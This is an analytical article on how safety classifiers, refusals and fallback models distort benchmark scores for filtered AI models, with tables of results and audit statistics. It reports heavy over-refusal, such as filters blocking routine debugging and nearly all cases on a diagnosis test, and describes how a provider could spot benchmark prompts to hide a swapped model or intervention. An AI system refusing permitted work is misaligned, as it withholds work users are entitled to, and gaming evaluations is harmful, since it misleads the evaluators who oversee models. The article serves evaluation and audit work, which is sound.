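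Nearly all of the loss came from the observability half of the benchmark, in which the model has to find a fault by reading the records of a running system. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the observability score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score for connecting software systems fell by 2 points. The result on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of work in law, banking and consulting, hardly changed.

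Mercor attributes the drop to the added safeguards. If nothing else changed and refusals counted as failures, the filters would have had to block about 28% of the observability tasks that they had previously let through. If Opus answered the blocked tasks in Fable's place, the share would have to be higher, because Opus would solve some of them. Either share would be consistent with RANE's report that the new classifier would interrupt some routine debugging, but confirming either would require counting the refusals.

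### Fable 5.1

Vals AI published much better evidence for Fable 5.1 in September. It ran the model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and then counted every task that had involved a fallback as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both results:

| Test | Blended | Refusal-as-failure | Tasks with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | Not given |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | Not given |
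| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% | Not given |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 23 of 267 |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 195 of 262 |

A reader who knows how many tasks were switched can also calculate the score on unswitched tasks alone. On SRE Bench, which has 262 tasks, Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it finished alone (42%), and the fallback models solved 32 of the other 195 (16%). The score for the same run is 22.90% (60 of 262) if the fallback models' successes count, 10.69% (28 of 262) if switched tasks count as failures, and 42% if switched tasks are excluded.

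None of the three shows how good an unfiltered Fable 5.1 would be. The 67 tasks that did not trigger the filter may have been the easy ones, in which case 42% is too high. Opus may also have struggled with work it took over halfway through, which would make 23% too low. SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large computer systems running. If the benchmark tests that, its tasks resemble the observability tasks in APEX-SWE, and both results suggest that cyber filters particularly interfere with diagnosing faults.

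Refusals and model switches affected Terminal-Bench scores much less. Fable 5.1 solved 211 of the 244 tasks it finished alone, or 86%, and the fallback models solved 16 of the remaining 23. The blended score of 85% is therefore a good estimate of the model's own performance, although a developer without fallback should expect 79%.

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a blended score of 66 at launch, compared with 62 for Fable 5 on the same version of the index. Fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens in the Fable 5.1 run. That figure can't be compared directly with the 8% reported for Fable 5, which is a share of tasks. One long answer can contain as many tokens as dozens of short ones, and a task can count as switched even if Opus wrote only its last few lines.

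Artificial Analysis now puts the fallback setting in the model's name. In its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, the Fable entries include the words "Default Fallback", while the Opus 5 entries do not. Readers can tell from the label that another model may have contributed, but not how much it contributed on each test.

The filters can also have little effect on security-related work if the tasks are of a kind they allow. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, the same as Opus 5, and they wrote that "it does security work now".

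### Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Refusals are harder to trace in the results for the newest models. In Snorkel AI's table for Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with a pass rate of 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra second with 34.2%. Both models have cyber filters. The table lists each model's cost, running time and token count, but not its refusals or switches.

Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by six tasks out of about 150. In June, the filters on Fable 5 affected many more than six tasks on the same benchmark. Readers can't tell from the published pass rates whether Opus 5.5 is better at the work or GPT-6 Astra lost a few tasks to its filters.

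## Can a score be trusted when filters change or cannot be seen?

A benchmark score for a filtered model applies only to the filters in use on the day of the test. Anthropic has changed Fable 5's filters several times without changing the model's name, so a careful evaluation from June can mislead a reader in September. Evaluators can record the refusals they see, but a hidden intervention aimed at one subject would be very hard for them to detect.

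### When the filters change but the name doesn't

Claude Fable 5 had different filters in June, July and August 2026, though developers requested it by the same name each time. Anthropic added a cyber classifier when the model returned in July and retrained the biology classifier in August. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* calls a score taken with the filters on "a moving target", because Anthropic can retune them at any time.

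The effect could be large on a test like GPQA Diamond, where the filters blocked about 80 of the 198 questions in June. If the August update cut that number by 85%, to 12, and Fable 5 correctly answered 94% of the questions that weren't blocked, both before and after the update, its score with refusals counted as failures would rise from 56% to 88% with no change in the model itself. The real rise was probably smaller, because Anthropic aimed the update at everyday health questions, education and clinical work, while GPQA's questions are graduate-level.

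A blended score should change less, but the score also depends on the fallback model, which has changed too. Blocked biology questions went to Opus 4.8 in June, and Anthropic's August post names Opus 5 as the fallback. Two blended scores for "Fable 5" can therefore come from different pairs of models.

An evaluator can check for a retuned filter without repeating the whole benchmark. For example, they could send the same 100 harmless biology questions every week and count the refusals. A fall from 40 refusals to 6 would be a clear sign that the old score was out of date.

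Models can also change under a fixed name. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints, each one provider's service for one model, and found lasting changes in eight of them within 23 days. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. The researchers also mention bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks.

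### Refusals recorded as wrong answers

Many evaluations score a refusal as zero, which UK AISI describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) shows how misleading the result can be. On RareBench, a test of medical diagnosis, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. It named the right diagnosis first in 0.36% of cases, while Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 scored between 20.9% and 27.7%.

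The paper says the 0.36% figure doesn't measure Fable 5's diagnostic ability. If the figure counts all 1,122 cases, it represents four correct answers. Fable 5 gave only six answers that could be scored, so its score on unswitched cases alone would then be 67%. Six cases are far too few to compare with another model's results on the whole test.

All 1,945 refused items across the researchers' benchmarks listed Fable 5 as the model, although the researchers had expected Opus 4.8 to answer the blocked questions, as Anthropic's launch material described. The fallback to Opus 4.8 probably didn't happen because developers using the API have to set it up themselves. On one test, 39 of the 305 refused responses contained substantial clinical reasoning, so an evaluator who looked only for blank answers would have missed about 13% of the refusals.

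A filter can also stop the model that grades the answers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, used Opus 4.8 as a judge of 100 exchanges, and Anthropic's service returned no usable judgement for five. The researchers listed those cases and left them out of the comparison. If an evaluator scored ungraded answers as zero instead, the tested model would lose points because of a filter on a different model.

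### How many requests would reveal a hidden intervention?

Fable 5's original safeguard against AI development would have left no refusal and no change of model to record. Anthropic expected it to affect 0.03% of traffic. If an auditor sends n requests that resemble ordinary traffic, and each has an independent 0.03% chance of being affected, the chance of including at least one affected request is:

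1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

An auditor who sends 1,000 requests has about a 26% chance of getting at least one weakened answer. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 10,000 requests. Even then, only about three of the answers would be weakened, and the auditor wouldn't know which ones.

An auditor who knows the targeted subject can send only tasks on that subject. Suppose Fable 5 would normally solve 60% of tasks about training language models, and the intervention lowers this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs this many tasks for each version:

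n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The middle part reflects the random variation in the two scores. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a smaller fall takes many more tasks. For a fall from 60% to 55%, the auditor would need about 1,530 tasks per version. The auditor would also need about that many if the filter recognised only half of the tasks, because the average fall would then be 5 points instead of 10.

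A benchmark company could run 385 tasks, but to measure the filters' effect it would also need a version of the same model that the filters don't affect. When Fable 5 launched, the obvious candidate was Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use. An older Claude model wouldn't be a suitable substitute, because it might score 10 points lower for reasons unrelated to the filters.

The auditor could try disguising the tasks instead. For example, the auditor might change a question about dividing a language model's training among 1,000 chips into one about dividing a weather simulation, and the filter might ignore the new version. But the new wording could make the task easier or harder. To measure this, the auditor would have to give both wordings to another model without the filter, with about 760 tasks in each of the four groups.

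### Tests for a swapped model

Researchers have developed tests for a related problem, where a provider advertises one model and secretly serves another, usually to save money. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to an API and to a trusted copy of the model, then count how often the answers match at each position. If answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, the API may be serving a different model. To check whether chance could explain the difference, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often a difference that large appears.

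Other tests use different clues:

- Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits, such as choosing 7 too often.
- Chauvin and colleagues look for short inputs that leave a model almost evenly split between two first words. Even a small change to the model can then make it choose one word every time.
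- *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how unlikely each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, and counts the answers that stand out.

| Test | Size of one test | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 20–25 prompts, about 10 answers each | Median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression or watermarking; 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints flagged |
| Zhang and colleagues | Set by a pilot study | With 30% of answers swapped, an average 85% chance of detection for pairs of models that the test could distinguish well enough |
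| Chauvin and colleagues | 5 prompts, 3 answers each | Lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 prompts, one answer each | With 10% of answers swapped, at least a 69% chance of detection in 13 of 16 settings |

Detection gets much harder when a provider swaps only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced 20% of a Llama model's answers with answers from a compressed version. The equality test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. *API-TAIL* is more sensitive, but in one setting it never detected the swap when 10% of the answers came from the previous release of the same model.

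Passing the equality test is also weak evidence that a service is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to three unofficial resellers, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested.

### Would these tests catch a filter aimed at one topic?

Most of them would miss it, because their prompts wouldn't trigger it. A filter on training language models, for example, wouldn't change the answer to a request for random digits.

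The equality test is easier to adapt, because the auditor can choose 25 prompts about training language models. But the auditor still needs something to compare the answers with. Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from the same API to see whether it has changed. That could reveal an intervention added after launch, but not one that was there on launch day, as Fable 5's was.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its answers on others. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code, their test detected the change even on unrelated Wikipedia prompts. The same test might detect that a provider had fine-tuned the model it serves to everyone. But if the provider used the altered weights only for flagged requests, the answers to the Wikipedia prompts would stay the same.

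The more sensitive methods need information that Anthropic doesn't provide. *API-TAIL* requires the model's weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of fine-tuning from log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. Only 23% of the endpoints accessible to the study through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned log probabilities. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic as offering none in March 2025.

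*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes examining reasoning summaries instead, which Claude does provide. But a separate model writes Claude's summaries, so the test might identify that model's style rather than Claude's.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned models to report when someone had added a steering vector to their activations, then tested them on 121 concepts that weren't in the training data. An outsider can't use this method on Fable 5, because it requires training the model being checked.

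Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a prompt change aimed at one topic, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They used system prompts to make models extremely cautious, in some runs only for one category of harmful request and in others only when a trigger phrase appeared. They then checked the models' responses to 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, for unusual patterns of refusal, such as refusing requests that most models answer but answering requests that most models refuse.

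With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the test caught 90% of the runs aimed at one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It used the answers of 171 other models as a baseline, so it did not require an unaltered copy of the suspect model.

The same idea might reveal a hidden loss of skill. For example, it would be suspicious if a model failed easy questions about distributed training but solved hard ones about databases. The model might also just be bad at distributed training, and ordinary weak spots like this could cause many false alarms. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested changes in refusals, not in answer quality, and didn't test models trained to evade detection.

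None of these studies shows that an outsider could detect steering or a prompt change that makes a closed model worse at one subject. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can prove which software and weights ran there. In their trial with a small model, the protection reduced output speed by less than 3% when the system handled 64 requests at once. Providers would have to adopt the hardware, and outsiders could detect a hidden intervention only if providers also let them inspect the software that applies it.

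### Private test questions and 30-day storage

A provider could also recognise an audit and change its behaviour only for the test. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could check incoming prompts against published benchmarks, answer the matches with the advertised model, and answer the rest with a cheaper one. A provider could similarly hide an intervention by switching it off for known test questions. The best protection is to use questions that the provider has never seen.

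ARC Prize has a private set of such questions, so it declined to run its verified tests under Fable 5's 30-day storage rule. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Fable 5 had no verified score from ARC Prize when Anthropic suspended the model three days after launch.

If ARC Prize's questions leaked into a training set, the leak couldn't be undone. A later model might remember the answers, and its score would no longer measure reasoning. Storing questions isn't the same as training on them, though, and ARC Prize's refusal isn't evidence that Anthropic would have misused them. Anthropic also has a reason to store conversations, since it checks them for misuse. But the storage rule discourages the evaluators whose private questions would be hardest for a provider to recognise.

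An evaluator could write new questions for every test and then retire them. This would be expensive, and a score might fall only because the new questions were harder. A provider could instead exempt evaluators' questions from storage, but it would then know which accounts belonged to evaluators and could treat those accounts differently. Evaluators could reduce that risk by sending some less sensitive questions through an ordinary account and comparing the results.

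### Testing with the filters off

A provider can switch off its classifiers for an evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. The results then show how dangerous the model could be without classifiers, but not how the public product performs, as with Anthropic's own Mythos 5 scores. If the classifiers stay on and block every attempt to write an exploit, the evaluator learns that they work on those attempts, but can't tell whether the model is able to write exploits.

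A model trained to refuse some requests may still do so when the classifiers are off, so switching them off doesn't necessarily show everything it can do. To measure ability, an evaluator therefore has to count the model's own refusals separately or test a version trained to refuse less.

Unfiltered access could also provide the comparison needed to detect hidden interventions. An institute with access to both versions could give each one 385 tasks about training language models and look for a gap in scores. It would need to run the public version through an ordinary account, in case the provider had exempted the institute's own account from the intervention. It would also need permission to publish a result the provider might not like.

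### What evaluators should publish with a score

These problems suggest that anyone who publishes a score for a filtered model should include five things:

- the model the evaluator requested and the model that answered each task, including any fallback
- the dates of the test, so that readers can tell which filters were in use
- the share of tasks refused or switched, divided by the category of the refusal
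- at least two scores, normally the blended and refusal-as-failure scores
- the access conditions, such as whether the classifiers were on, which kind of account the evaluator used, and whether the provider stored the questions.

The dates matter even for one evaluator's results, as Mercor found when Fable 5's lead on its software benchmark shrank after the July change.

Vals AI's September results for Fable 5.1 come closest to this standard. It named the fallback models, published two scores for each test, and gave the number of switched tasks for some tests, but it didn't break the switches down by category. It had also published two scores for Fable 5 in June. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. That figure is based on the subject of the question, which doesn't always match the category of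 the classifier that blocked it.

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran Fable 5 alone, Fable 5 with fallback, and Opus 4.8 alone on identical prompts. This design is particularly useful because it shows whether the combination does better than the fallback model alone. Their pilot also shows why refusals need to be counted on every kind of test. Opus 5's classifier refused every query, even though the prompts asked models to predict the output of tiny computer programs.

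Other evaluations meet parts of the standard. Artificial Analysis reported how often Fable 5 fell back to Opus but gave only a blended score. Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks Fable 5 finished alone from those where it switched models, but its published figures are inconsistent. The biomedical study counted refusals and checked which model each response named, but had no fallback and so no blended score. Anthropic's system card identifies the version used in each test but gives no blended cybersecurity score for the public version.

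Refusal categories should be the easiest gap to close. Anthropic's API already returns a category with most refusals, and Inspect records it when a task ends in a refusal. When a fallback model answers instead, Inspect doesn't record the category of the original refusal. An evaluator can keep these categories by running the test without fallback and then sending the refused tasks to a second model.
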